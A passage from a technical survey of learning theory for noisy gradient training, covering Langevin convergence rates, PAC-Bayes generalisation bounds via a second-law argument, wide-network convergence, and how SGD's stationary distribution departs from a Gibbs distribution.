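where $\pi$ is the Gaussian factor for one neuron. *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics and Energy Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020) proves that $E$ has a unique minimiser and that the process converges to it, exponentially fast if the regularisation is strong. The minimiser has a Gibbs form, $\mu^*(\theta) \propto \pi(\theta)\,e^{-\beta_1F'(\mu^*,\theta)}$, where $F'(\mu,\theta)$ is the rate at which the loss changes as neurons with weights $\theta$ join the mixture.

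Later proofs of the exponential rate assume a log-Sobolev inequality and need three steps. For any $\mu$, let $p_\mu \propto \pi\,e^{-\beta_1F'(\mu,\cdot)}$.

1. Along the dynamics, $E$ falls at the rate $\frac{1}{\beta_1^2}\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\|\nabla\ln(\mu/p_\mu)\|^2$.
2. If every $p_\mu$ satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality with constant $C$, that rate is at least $\frac{2}{C\beta_1^2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,p_\mu)$.
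3. Because $F$ is convex, $E(\mu) - E(\mu^*) \le \frac{1}{\beta_1}\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,p_\mu)$.

Together they make the excess free energy shrink at least as fast as $e^{-2t/(\beta_1C)}$. Weight decay enters at the second step, where it contributes a Gaussian with log-Sobolev constant $1/\lambda$. If $F'$ varies by at most $r$, Holley and Stroock's result multiplies this constant by at most $e^{\beta_1r}$ for one neuron. With 1,000 neurons, $\beta_1 = 10$ and $r = 1$, this multiplier is $e^{10}$, about 22,000. Applying the same argument to all the weights at once, with a loss that also varies by 1, would give $e^{10{,}000}$.

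*Uniform-in-time propagation of chaos for mean field Langevin dynamics* (Chen, Ren and Wang, 2023) bounds the difference between real networks, which have finitely many neurons, and the infinite-width limit. It shows that the distribution of $n$ interacting neurons approaches the infinite-width solution at an exponential rate that doesn't depend on $n$, up to an error of order $1/n$ per neuron that doesn't grow with time. The result holds with ordinary weight decay, whereas earlier work needed a penalty that grows faster than the square of the weights.

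The exponential dependence on $\beta_1$ remains, and precision requires a large $\beta_1$. With $k$ weights per neuron, noise adds $d/(2\beta) = k/(2\beta_1)$ to the objective. For 784 inputs and $\beta_1 = 10$ this is 39, though much of it may be in the penalty. *Local convergence of mean-field Langevin dynamics* (2026) improves the rate for a process that starts near the solution by replacing the log-Sobolev constant with the Poincaré constant. At low temperatures the log-Sobolev constant is typically larger by a factor of about $\beta_1$, so the improvement doesn't remove the exponential.

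Tsipory and colleagues object that nobody has verified these inequalities with usable constants for neural networks, that the mean-field theory mostly covers two or three layers, and that most practical networks don't average their neurons as that theory assumes. Their own convergence theorem covers deep networks of finite width and doesn't rely on mixing.

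## Do the guarantees hold before training reaches that distribution?

Barriers can trap the weights in one basin for longer than anyone trains, so a guarantee for weights drawn from the Gibbs distribution may never apply. A guarantee at time $t$ has to cover the distribution $p_t$ of the weights at that time, however far it is from stationary. Early bounds of this kind grew with training time. Weight decay can stop the growth, but in most proofs it does so only after the bound has become useless. A more recent argument uses weight decay differently and gives a bound that doesn't change with time.

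### Stopping the gap from growing

Suppose we train on two datasets that differ in one example, and let $p_t$ and $p'_t$ be the resulting distributions. If one example has little influence on the weights, the generalisation gap is small. When each example's loss is $K$-Lipschitz, the two gradients differ by at most $2K/N$, and the Fokker–Planck equation gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,p'_t) \;\le\; -\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_t}\Big\|\nabla\ln\frac{p_t}{p'_t}\Big\|^2 + \frac{2\beta K^2}{N^2}.$$

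The noise blurs the two distributions into each other, while the differing example pushes them apart. If $p'_t$ satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality with constant $C$ at every moment, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,p'_t) \;\le\; \frac{2C\beta^2K^2}{N^2}\Big(1-e^{-t/(\beta C)}\Big).$$

The divergence grows in proportion to time at first, then levels off at exactly the value that the stability argument gave for the Gibbs distribution.

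The hard part is the log-Sobolev inequality, which has to hold throughout training and not only at the end. Li, Luo and Qiao (2019), in *On Generalization Error Bounds of Noisy Gradient Methods for Non-Convex Learning*, prove one for weight decay plus a loss whose size never exceeds some number $r$. Their result corresponds to $C = e^{8\beta r}/(\beta\gamma)$, and the expected gap is then at most

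$$\frac{2rK\,e^{4\beta r}}{N}\sqrt{\frac{\beta}{\gamma}\Big(1-e^{-\gamma t\,e^{-8\beta r}}\Big)}.$$

Early in training this is about $2rK\sqrt{\beta t}/N$, which does not depend on the decay coefficient. It levels off only after a time of order $e^{8\beta r}/\gamma$, which for $r = 1$ and $\beta = 10$ is $5\times10^{34}/\gamma$. With $N = 60{,}000$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $r = K = 1$, the final level is 0.0026 at $\beta = 1$, 0.20 at $\beta = 2$ and 13 at $\beta = 3$. A gap in error rate cannot exceed 1, so the limit is informative only up to about $\beta = 2$. At that temperature a perfect network is only about seven times as probable, relative to the prior, as one with a loss of 1, so the process learns almost nothing.

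Farghly and Rebeschini (2021), in *Time-independent Generalization Bounds for SGLD in Non-convex Settings*, drop the limit on the size of the loss and also cover the step-by-step algorithm. They measure the distance between the two runs' weight distributions by how far the weights must move to turn one into the other. A minibatch of $B$ examples includes the differing example in a fraction $B/N$ of steps, and in those steps the distance grows by at most $2K\eta$. In the other steps both runs follow the same dynamics, and the distance shrinks by a factor of $e^{-\eta/C_1}$. These effects balance at a distance of roughly $2KC_1B/(N-B)$. In full-gradient training every step includes the differing example, so the argument breaks down and the bound grows indefinitely.

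The time constant $C_1$ depends on the decay. For $\gamma < M$ it contains the factor

$$\exp\!\left[\frac{2\beta K^2(M-\gamma)}{\gamma^2}\right],$$

which is $e^{40}$, or about $2\times10^{17}$, for $K = M = 1$, $\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. For $\gamma \ge M$ the exponential disappears. The table gives the whole constant for the same $K$, $M$ and $\beta$.

| Decay coefficient | Time constant $C_1$ |
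|---|---|
| 0.005 | $e^{796{,}015}$ |
| 0.1 | $e^{1{,}809}$ |
| 0.5 | $8\times10^{19}$ |
| 0.9 | 1,300 |
| 1 | 160 |
| 2 | 40 |

The improvement at $\gamma = M$ occurs because the curvature of an $M$-smooth loss is never below $-M$, so a decay of at least $M$ makes the penalised loss convex and removes every barrier. Decay this strong would also prevent a deep network from learning most of what it otherwise could. If a network has at least two trainable layers, no biases and an activation that maps zero to zero, the gradient of the loss vanishes when all the weights are zero. A strictly convex penalised loss would then have its only minimum there, where the network always outputs zero.

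The step-by-step version adds an error of order $\sqrt{\eta d}$. Farghly and Rebeschini remove it by taking $\eta$ proportional to $1/(N^2d)$. For 60,000 examples and 400,000 weights, $1/(N^2d)$ is about $7\times10^{-16}$. Without the Lipschitz assumption, their bound contains $1/\sqrt{\eta}$, so it gets worse as $\eta$ shrinks.

Futami and Fujisawa (2023), in *Time-Independent Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD*, remove that factor by comparing runs on two entirely separate datasets, which gives a rate of $1/\sqrt N$ whatever the step size. For a general dissipative loss, their constants include the log-Sobolev constant of the Gibbs distribution, which can be exponentially large. For a bounded loss with weight decay, they show that the influence of earlier gradients on the gap decays exponentially, at a rate proportional to $\gamma e^{-8\beta r}$. At $\beta = 10$ and $r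 = 1$, this decay is so slow that early gradients would count as much as late ones in any real training run.

All three proofs need the process to forget differences between datasets, and without convexity they can guarantee only very slow forgetting.

### The second-law argument

Harel and colleagues avoid this by comparing $p_t$ with the prior $\pi$, the Gaussian factor from weight decay, instead of with another training run. They mainly use a version of the second law of thermodynamics that Thomas Cover formulated in 1994. If a Markov process has a stationary distribution $p_\infty$, then $\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,p_\infty)$ never increases with $t$.

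For $s < t$, $\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,p_\infty)$ is at most $\mathrm{KL}(p_s\,\|\,p_\infty)$. Suppose the same process runs from two distributions at time $s$, $p_s$ and $p_\infty$. Both runs have the same transition probabilities, so the KL divergence between their joint distributions over the states at times $s$ and $t$ is exactly $\mathrm{KL}(p_s\,\|\,p_\infty)$. Ignoring the state at time $s$ cannot increase the divergence, and it leaves $\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,p_\infty)$ because the second run is still at $p_\infty$. This argument does not require the process to converge.

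Now start training from the prior, so that $p_0 = \pi$. With $\ln(p_\infty/\pi) = -\beta L_S - \ln Z$, where $Z$ is the normalising constant relative to the prior,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,\pi) = \mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,p_\infty) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[L_S] - \ln Z,$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,p_\infty) \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_\infty) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[L_S] + \ln Z.$$

Substituting the second line into the first cancels $\ln Z$, the one quantity that nobody can compute for a large network:

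$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,\pi) \;\le\; \beta\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[L_S] - \mathbb{E}_{p_t}[L_S]\big) \;\le\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}\,L_S(\theta_0).$$

During training, the KL divergence of the weight distribution $p_t$ from the prior $\pi$ can grow by at most $\beta$ nats for each unit by which the expected training loss falls. Equivalently, the free energy $\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[L_S] + \mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,\pi)/\beta$ never exceeds its starting value.

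The PAC-Bayes bound then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training set and at every time $t$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_t}\big[E_D(\theta_t) - E_S(\theta_t)\big] \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\beta\,\mathbb{E}\,L_S(\theta_0) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where $E_S$ and $E_D$ are the training and test error of one network. The first term in the numerator is the ceiling already found for a draw from the Gibbs distribution, and it now holds throughout training. For an initial loss of $\ln 2$, $N = 60{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound is 0.007 at $\beta = 2$, where the limit of Li and colleagues was 0.20, and 0.010 at $\beta = 10$.

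The guarantee holds on average over many runs. To cover a single run, Harel and colleagues have to replace the average initial loss with its largest possible value. With Gaussian initial weights and an ordinary logistic loss, that value is infinite, so a guarantee for one trained network needs a bounded loss.

### Results on three image datasets

Harel and colleagues trained classifiers with SGLD on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and SVHN, merging each dataset's classes into two. They trained a network with four hidden layers for 60 passes through the data on the first two, and a convolutional network for 80 passes on SVHN. All figures are percentages, and the last column gives the range of the bound across the datasets.

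| Inverse temperature | MNIST: training / test error | Fashion-MNIST: training / test error | SVHN: training / test error | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01N$ | – | – | 7.5 / 10.3 | 5.9 |
| $0.03N$ | 10.7 / 11.6 | 10.0 / 10.9 | 4.4 / 6.7 | 10.2–11.7 |
| $0.15N$ | 5.0 / 4.9 | 7.7 / 8.0 | 2.5 / 4.5 | 22.8–26.1 |
| $0.4N$ | 2.8 / 3.6 | 6.4 / 7.2 | 1.8 / 3.7 | 37.2–42.7 |
| $0.7N$ | 2.0 / 2.8 | 5.7 / 6.9 | 1.5 / 3.6 | 49.3–56.5 |
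| $N$ | 1.6 / 2.8 | 5.3 / 6.8 | 1.2 / 3.4 | 58.9–67.5 |
| $2N$ | 0.9 / 2.6 | 4.3 / 6.7 | 0.9 / 3.7 | 83.3–95.4 |
| no noise | 0.0 / 2.3 | 2.5 / 6.8 | – | above 100 |

The guarantee is strongest when training is very noisy. Adding the training error to the bound limits the test error on MNIST to 21% at $\beta = 0.03N$ and 53% at $0.7N$, but the actual test error falls from 11.6% to 2.8%. Choosing the temperature by minimising the bound would therefore produce a much worse network.

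The square-root form is also looser than necessary. Putting the same divergence into Maurer's form of the PAC-Bayes bound, which has $\mathrm{kl}$ on the left, lowers the limit for MNIST at $0.03N$ to about 18%. For SVHN at the same temperature, the limit is about 10%, against a test error of 6.7%. The SVHN guarantee is fairly tight, and the network has learned the task, though less well than it would in a colder run.

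Noise narrowed the gap in these runs mostly by raising the training error. On Fashion-MNIST the gap was 4.3 percentage points without noise and 1.2 points at $0.7N$, but the test errors were 6.8% and 6.9%. On MNIST the noise-free network had the lowest test error of all.

Noise helped on an artificial task where the label is the parity of three hidden positions in a 70-bit string. Harel and colleagues found that networks with $\beta$ of $N^2$ or more overfitted, while those with $\beta$ between $1.5N$ and $12N$ generalised better. With an initial loss of at least $\ln 2$, the bound is above one half throughout that range, so it doesn't explain the improvement.

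The experiments also differ from the theorem in using discrete steps rather than continuous time. SGLD with a learning rate of 0.01 has a somewhat different stationary distribution, and the second law applies to that distribution. Harel and colleagues say that extending the bound would be straightforward if the new distribution were known, but that finding it is usually hard.

### How much decay the theorem requires

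Weight decay has two roles in the proof. It makes a stationary distribution exist, and its Gaussian factor has to match the distribution of the initial weights. If the initial weights have variance $1/\lambda_0$ while the Gaussian factor has variance $1/\lambda$, the divergence between the two,

$$\frac d2\Big(\ln\frac{\lambda_0}{\lambda} - 1 + \frac{\lambda}{\lambda_0}\Big),$$

joins the numerator of the bound. For 400,000 weights and a decay 10% too weak, this comes to about 1,070 nats. With 60,000 examples, those nats alone would make the bound 0.09. If the decay is half as strong as it should be, the cost is 38,600 nats and the bound is useless. A mismatch in a small layer is harmless, since the cost is proportional to the number of weights affected. Halving the decay on 128 output weights adds only 12 nats.

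For a layer of 256 units and $\beta = N = 60{,}000$, the matching weight-decay coefficient is about 0.004. This is an ordinary value, so Harel and colleagues' remark that the decay had little effect is plausible there. But the bound is useful only at higher temperatures, which require much stronger decay, with coefficients of 0.011 at $\beta = 0.4N$ and 0.14 at $\beta = 0.03N$. At a learning rate of 0.01, a coefficient of 0.14 is far from negligible, since it would shrink a weight that does not affect the loss by a factor of 2.7 in about 700 steps.

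A weak decay leads to the same problem. A coefficient of 0.0001 with 256-unit layers matches the initialisation at $\beta = 2.6$ million, or $43N$, far above the value at which the bound becomes vacuous.

In the matched case, the decay exactly offsets the spreading that the noise causes. Without the decay, the weights would slowly drift away from the prior even if they had learned nothing.

Weight decay doesn't explain generalisation by limiting what the network can represent. Harel and colleagues prove that networks of constant depth can fit any labelling of $m$ points with only about $m$ weights, even when every weight is at most one over the square root of the width of the preceding layer. Networks with weights of the size that standard initialisation suggests can therefore memorise their data, and the noise prevents them from doing so.

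Maurer and colleagues point out that bounds of this type hold equally for random labels, where the test error is one half. If the gap between training and test error is at most 0.10 at $\beta = 0.03N$, the training error on random labels must therefore stay above about 40%. On the true MNIST labels, the training error at that temperature was 10.7%. The test error is at most the training error plus the bound on the gap. Since that bound is the same for true and random labels, the lower training error is what gives the true labels a better guarantee.

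Another bound from Li and colleagues does distinguish true labels from random ones. It replaces the Lipschitz constant with the squared gradients measured along the training path, and in their experiments the sum of these squares was much larger for random labels. The bound grows with the number of steps, though slowly once the gradients have become small.

A training process can generalise at the start and end but not in between. Harel and colleagues construct a process whose initial and final distributions don't depend on the training data, but which has a large generalisation gap partway through. Their theorem doesn't cover this process because its stationary distribution is not a Gibbs distribution relative to its initial one.

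### A sharper bound when training has partly converged

The second law guarantees only that the divergence from the Gibbs distribution doesn't rise. If it has fallen, Maurer and colleagues can do better. Write

$$\rho_t = \frac{\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,p_\infty)}{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_\infty)}$$

for the fraction of the initial divergence that remains. Using this fraction in the calculation above, instead of replacing it with 1, gives

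$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,\pi) \;\le\; \rho_t\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[L_S] + (1-\rho_t)\int_0^\beta \ell(b)\,db,$$

where $\ell(b)$ is again the average training loss of the Gibbs distribution at inverse temperature $b$. The bound starts at the value of Harel and colleagues and moves towards the area under the loss curve, which can remain informative for $\beta$ above $N$.

In the regression example with $\beta = 1{,}000$, the bound starts at 1,125 nats and falls towards 289. The curvature of the loss and the weight decay together make $\rho_t$ fall at least as fast as $e^{-1.8t}$. At a learning rate of 0.01, the bound is about 425 nats after 100 steps and about 292 after 300. The true divergence at stationarity is 116 nats. The bound is higher there by $\beta$ times the final training loss, which the proposition leaves out.

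For a deep network, nobody can measure $\rho_t$. Maurer and colleagues bound it by $e^{-2t/(\beta C)}$, but this bound stays close to 1 for any realistic training time if the log-Sobolev constant $C$ is exponentially large.

That estimate may be too pessimistic, because barriers slow mixing without necessarily making $\rho_t$ large. Take the solutions A and B with losses 0.10 and 0.11 at $\beta = 1{,}000$. A process near B needs about 14 million steps to reach A, but if it has settled within its own basin, its divergence from the Gibbs distribution is only the negative logarithm of that basin's Gibbs probability, or 10 nats. In the regression example the initial divergence was 836 nats, so being stuck at B would correspond to a $\rho_t$ of about 0.01. Directions that don't affect the loss add nothing to the divergence either, since their weights start at the prior and stay there. For generalisation,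 settling within a basin may therefore matter much more than finding the right one, though no one has shown this for a real network.

### Can the training loss be small as well?

A bound on the gap is of little use if the noise keeps the training loss high. Tsipory and colleagues use the second law to prove that noisy training with weight decay reaches a low training loss in wide networks.

Their proof tracks the neural tangent kernel during training. This is an $N\times N$ matrix whose entry for two examples is the inner product of the gradients of the network's outputs on them. The entry measures how much a training step on one example changes the output on the other. With squared error and no noise, the loss falls at a relative rate of at least $2\kappa/N$, where $\kappa$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel. At initialisation $\kappa$ is at least proportional to the width $n$, except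 with a probability of about $e^{-cn/(N\ln N)}$ for some constant $c$.

Earlier proofs usually kept the kernel well behaved by showing that the weights hardly move. The second law can be used instead. For a bounded loss, the density of $p_t$ relative to the prior never exceeds $e^{\beta\max L_S}$, so an event that is rare enough at initialisation stays rare throughout training, wherever the weights go. Squared error is unbounded, so Tsipory and colleagues prove a version that uses averages of $e^{\beta L_S}$ over the initial weights. A badly behaved kernel then stays improbable as long as the width is well above $\beta N$, up to logarithms.

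The theorem covers networks of any fixed depth with smooth activations, no biases, bounded labels and inputs that are not too similar. The activation in the last hidden layer has to be bounded. The expected training loss then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,L_S(\theta_t) \;\le\; \big(\mathbb{E}\,L_S(\theta_0) - L_{\text{floor}}\big)\,e^{-c'nt/N} + L_{\text{floor}},$$

with another constant $c'$. With standard initialisation, the floor is of order $N/\beta$ for one hidden layer and $N^2/\beta$ for deeper networks. The rate doesn't depend on the temperature, in contrast to rates that come from log-Sobolev constants.

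The $N/\beta$ term agrees with the earlier calculation for the Gibbs distribution, in which each steep direction adds $1/(2\beta)$ to the training loss. Near weights that fit $N$ examples exactly, the squared error curves in at most $N$ directions, so noise adds up to $N/(2\beta)$ to the loss. The floor for deep networks may be larger only because the proof is loose.

Leaving out constants and logarithms, a floor of 0.1 with 60,000 examples requires $\beta = 600{,}000$ and 36 billion hidden units for one hidden layer. Even at the smallest $\beta$ that their theorem permits, Tsipory and colleagues need a width of order $N^2$ for one hidden layer and $N^3$ for deeper networks, which is more than the $N^{5/3}$ and $N^2$ that comparable theorems need for noise-free training. The advantage is that their theorem allows the weights to move far. In experiments with one hidden layer and $\beta$ between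 $10N$ and $100N$, the gradients of the network's outputs turned well away from their initial directions, and the training loss levelled off at values proportional to $1/\beta$.

Tsipory and colleagues' theorem guarantees a small training loss only when $\beta$ is well above $N$, while Harel and colleagues' theorem guarantees a small generalisation gap only when $\beta$ is well below $N$. The two theorems therefore can't both give a useful result for the same network. At $\beta = 10N$, the lowest value in Tsipory and colleagues' experiments, Harel and colleagues' bound on the gap exceeds 1 for any initial loss above 0.2.

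Better proofs would not remove the conflict, because the convergence theorem applies to any labels, including random ones. If it held with $\beta$ far below $N$, training would reach a low loss on random labels with a small generalisation gap, so the network would predict random labels on new data, which is impossible. Memorising $N$ random binary labels requires a divergence of at least about $0.69N$ nats, and training can produce a divergence of at most $\beta$ times the initial loss. With an initial loss of about 1, memorisation therefore needs $\beta$ to be at least about $0.69N$. The loss added by the noise suggests the same threshold. At $\beta = N$, the noise adds up to one half, which is also the loss of a network that outputs zero for every label of $\pm1$.

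Tsipory and colleagues conclude that a convergence result at smaller $\beta$ must assume some structure in the labels. Real data evidently have such structure, since the SVHN network reached 4.4% training error at $\beta = 0.03N$. In linear regression, the loss and the bound can provably both be small when there are far more examples than weights. For deep networks, low training loss at temperatures where the gap bound is useful has been shown only in experiments.

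## Does ordinary stochastic gradient descent sample from a Gibbs distribution?

The theorems so far assume added Gaussian noise of equal strength in all directions, but the only noise in ordinary SGD comes from its minibatches, and its strength varies by direction. With weight decay, SGD still has a stationary distribution under fairly mild conditions, and $\eta/B$ acts much like a temperature. But this distribution is generally not the Gibbs distribution of the penalised loss. The two differ most in the directions that the training data do not constrain, where weight decay matters most.

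### The ratio η/B as a temperature

Let $C(\theta)$ be the covariance of the gradient of a single random training example. A minibatch of $B$ independent examples then has gradient noise with covariance $C/B$. Weight decay adds nothing to this noise, because its pull is the same for every example. If $C$ were $c$ times the identity matrix, each SGD step would add variance $\eta^2c/B$ to every weight. An SGLD step adds $2\eta/\beta$, so the two agree when

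$$\frac{1}{\beta} = \frac{\eta\,c}{2B}.$$

Doubling the learning rate or halving the batch size therefore doubles the temperature.

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, work out what happens near a minimum when $C$ is not a multiple of the identity. They assume that the noise is Gaussian, that its covariance is constant in the region where the weights move, that the steps are small enough for continuous time, and that the loss is quadratic in that region. The stationary distribution is then a Gaussian centred on the minimum, and its covariance $V$ solves

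$$(H+\gamma I)V + V(H+\gamma I) = \frac{\eta}{B}\,C,$$

where $H$ is again the Hessian of the training loss. Taking the trace of both sides shows that the noise raises the average penalised loss by $\eta\,\mathrm{Tr}(C)/(4B)$. For a Gibbs distribution the increase is $d/(2\beta)$. The two match if $1/\beta$ is $\eta/(2B)$ times the average gradient variance per weight. Mandt and colleagues reach the same value by another route, choosing the learning rate that brings SGD closest in KL divergence to a Bayesian posterior, for which $\beta = N$.

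They checked the covariance formula on a linear regression that predicts wine quality, and it closely matched the observed scatter of the weights. They also showed that momentum changes the size of $V$ but not its shape. At the common momentum setting of 0.9, the temperature is ten times higher than without momentum.

Zantedeschi and Muthuraman (2026), in *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, confirm the scaling by proving that, for small steps, the fluctuations around a well-behaved minimum have a covariance proportional to $\eta/B$, the ratio of learning rate to batch size. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) models the temperature in networks with normalisation layers as depending on the weight decay as well.

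Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025), in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, measured a temperature without assuming a formula for it. In a Gibbs distribution, $1/\beta$ is the rate at which the average loss rises with the entropy of the weights. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at many fixed learning rates, for 1.6 million steps each, and estimated the entropy from the distances between 1,000 successive weight vectors. When the network was too small to fit all its data, the measured temperature rose smoothly with the learning rate. This is a fairly weak test, because they define the temperature so that the Gibbs relation holds and can check only that such a temperature exists and increases with the learning rate. The entropy estimate may also be biased because the weights have so many dimensions, and they held the length of the weight vector fixed instead of using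 weight decay.

### Noise that misses most directions and fades with the loss

Minibatch noise cannot be equally strong in all directions in an overparameterised network. It is a combination of the differences between the gradients of the $N$ training examples and their average. Barbieri, Bonforte and Ibarrondo (2025), in *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?*, point out that the noise covariance has rank at most $N-1$ because these differences sum to zero. The network of 400,000 weights that Maurer and colleagues trained on 2,000 images would have noise in at most 1,999 directions at any point, or 0.5% of the total. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, measured ranks between 0.3% and 2% of the number of weights in networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

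The noise also depends on the weights. *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (Ziyin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) notes that the noise vanishes wherever the training loss is zero. If no example's loss can be negative and the average is zero, each example's loss is at its minimum and has zero gradient, so every minibatch gradient is zero too. *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* (2023) finds the same for linear networks trained on clean labels, where the weights stop fluctuating.

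Weight decay prevents an exact fit, so it keeps some of the noise alive, but very little. Take one weight $\theta$, inputs $x$ from a standard Gaussian and exact labels $y = x$. The penalised minimum lies at $1/(1+\gamma)$, slightly short of the true value 1, and there the gradient of a single example has variance

$$\frac{2\gamma^2}{(1+\gamma)^2}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.001$ the gradient variance is about $2\times10^{-6}$. If the labels had random errors with variance 0.25, it would be about 0.25, or 125,000 times as large. Ziyin and colleagues derive the general version for any number of weights. A network that nearly interpolates clean data therefore has a very low temperature, which weight decay raises only in proportion to $\gamma^2$.

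Sadrtdinov and colleagues saw this cooling when they widened their network from 8 to 64 channels, so that it could fit every training image. At moderate learning rates the wider network behaved like the smaller one, but at low learning rates its loss and entropy kept falling together, and its measured temperature decayed towards zero. Chaudhari and Soatto had found that the spectrum of the noise covariance looked almost the same at 20%, 40% and 100% of training, and they treated it as constant. That may be a fair approximation while the loss is still substantial, but it can't hold for a network that goes on to fit its data exactly.

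The assumption that the noise is Gaussian is less of a problem. *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* shows that the variance of gradient noise is finite for the usual activations and losses when the data are bounded, as images are. Some researchers had argued that the noise has such heavy tails that its variance is infinite. In the paper's tests on CIFAR-10 classifiers, the noise was closer to Gaussian at larger batch sizes, so the apparent heavy tails probably come from small batches.

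### A quadratic minimum with weight decay

In linear regression with label noise of variance $\sigma^2$, each example's gradient at the minimum is its input times its label error, so the gradient noise has covariance $C = \sigma^2H$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the loss. The noise is therefore stronger in steeper directions and absent in flat ones. For deep networks, $C$ is only approximately proportional to $H$, and Ziyin and colleagues warn that the approximation can be poor.

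Consider one direction with curvature $h$, and let $u$ be the distance from the penalised minimum along it. One step of SGD is

$$u_{k+1} = \big(1-\eta(h+\gamma)\big)u_k + \eta\,\varepsilon_k, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon_k) = \frac{\sigma^2h}{B}.$$

At stationarity the variance of $u$ is the same before and after the step. Solving for it, and dropping a correction that is small when $\eta(h+\gamma)$ is small, gives

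$$\mathrm{Var}(u) = \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2B}\cdot\frac{h}{h+\gamma}.$$

The Gibbs distribution instead has variance $\frac{1}{\beta(h+\gamma)}$. The variance under stochastic gradient descent has an extra factor $h$ in the numerator, so each direction has its own temperature, $\eta\sigma^2h/(2B)$, proportional to its curvature.

The table uses $\eta = 0.01$, $B = 64$, $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ and $\gamma = 0.0001$. The Gibbs distribution has an inverse temperature of 51,200, which makes it agree with stochastic gradient descent at curvature 1.

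| Curvature | Standard deviation under SGD | Standard deviation under Gibbs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0044 | 0.0044 |
| 0.01 | 0.0044 | 0.044 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0031 | 0.31 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00044 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.44 |

SGD scatters the weights about equally in every direction whose curvature is well above $\gamma$. Where the curvature is well below $\gamma$, weight decay pulls the weights towards zero and there is almost no noise to spread them out. In directions that the data don't constrain at all, the weights collapse to zero, while the Gibbs distribution spreads them with the full variance $1/(\beta\gamma)$ of the Gaussian factor. SGD therefore ends up near the shortest solution in the valley of Krogh and Hertz, much as noise-free training with weight decay would. Barbieri and colleagues prove a general form of this collapse for a quadratic loss with some noiseless directions that the curvature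 doesn't couple to the noisy ones. The distribution converges to a Gaussian in the noisy directions and to a single point in the others.

Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021), in *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, tested the prediction of equal scatter. They resumed training a ResNet-18, a convolutional image classifier, after it had converged on ImageNet, and followed its weights along two directions whose curvatures differed about sixfold. A Gibbs distribution would be about 2.4 times as wide along the flatter direction, but the weights spread about equally along both. This supports the formula for steep directions with weak decay, but the experiment did not test flat directions, where the difference from the Gibbs distribution is largest.

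The collapse undermines the guarantees on test error. Under the Gibbs distribution, a direction with curvature 0.000001 adds about 0.00002 nats to the KL divergence from the Gaussian factor. Under SGD, the distribution in that direction is a thousand times narrower than the Gaussian factor, which adds 6.4 nats. Ten thousand such directions would add 64,000 nats, making a PAC-Bayes bound with 60,000 examples useless. With exactly free directions, the divergence is infinite. The second-law argument of Harel and colleagues also fails, because it starts from the divergence of the initial weights from the stationary distribution, which is infinite too.

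The collapse takes time, however. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.0001$, a free weight shrinks by a factor of 2.7 in a million steps. Sixty passes through 60,000 images in batches of 64 take about 56,000 steps, which would shrink the weight by only 5 or 6%. With the stronger settings of D'Angelo and colleagues' image classifier, the same 2.7-fold shrinkage takes only 2,000 steps. Whether free directions keep their initial spread or collapse therefore depends heavily on the product $\eta\gamma$ and the length of the run.

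### A different potential, and circulating weights

Chaudhari and Soatto describe SGD's stationary distribution as $e^{-\Phi/T}$ with $T = \eta/(2B)$, for some potential $\Phi$, and prove that $\Phi$ equals the loss only when the noise is equally strong in all directions. At the quadratic minimum above, the potential is easy to write down. The Gibbs distribution has a precision (one over the variance) of $\beta(h+\gamma)$, so weight decay adds a constant to the curvature. The precision under SGD is

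$$\frac{2B}{\eta\sigma^2}\Big(1+\frac{\gamma}{h}\Big),$$

so weight decay hardly matters in steep directions and dominates in flat ones.

They also make the more surprising claim that SGD keeps moving along closed loops even in this modified landscape. Uneven noise allows probability to circulate, which cannot happen in Langevin dynamics. Near a quadratic minimum, this circulation occurs exactly when $H$ and $C$ have no common set of axes. If the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian, the two share their axes, so plain SGD has a changed potential but no circulation. The amount of circulation in real networks therefore depends on how far their noise departs from that proportionality.

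Chaudhari and Soatto illustrate the loops with a two-dimensional landscape in which the process circles a saddle point instead of resting at either minimum. But they specify the force directly, and a rotating force is not the gradient of any loss, so the example illustrates what circulation could do without showing that SGD circulates. They also trained a small network on shrunken MNIST digits for 100,000 passes. The changes in its weights had an excess of slow oscillations, and the weights stayed correlated over long periods. The correlations alone would be weak evidence of circulation, since a weight in a flat direction also moves slowly without it.

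Kunin and colleagues found clearer signs of rotation in their ResNet-18 when they plotted position against velocity along each direction. Their model of training includes momentum, which produces oscillations even when the noise and the curvature have the same axes. They disagree that the paths close, because each direction oscillates at a frequency set by its own curvature, and a path that combines many unrelated frequencies should fill a surface without ever returning to its start.

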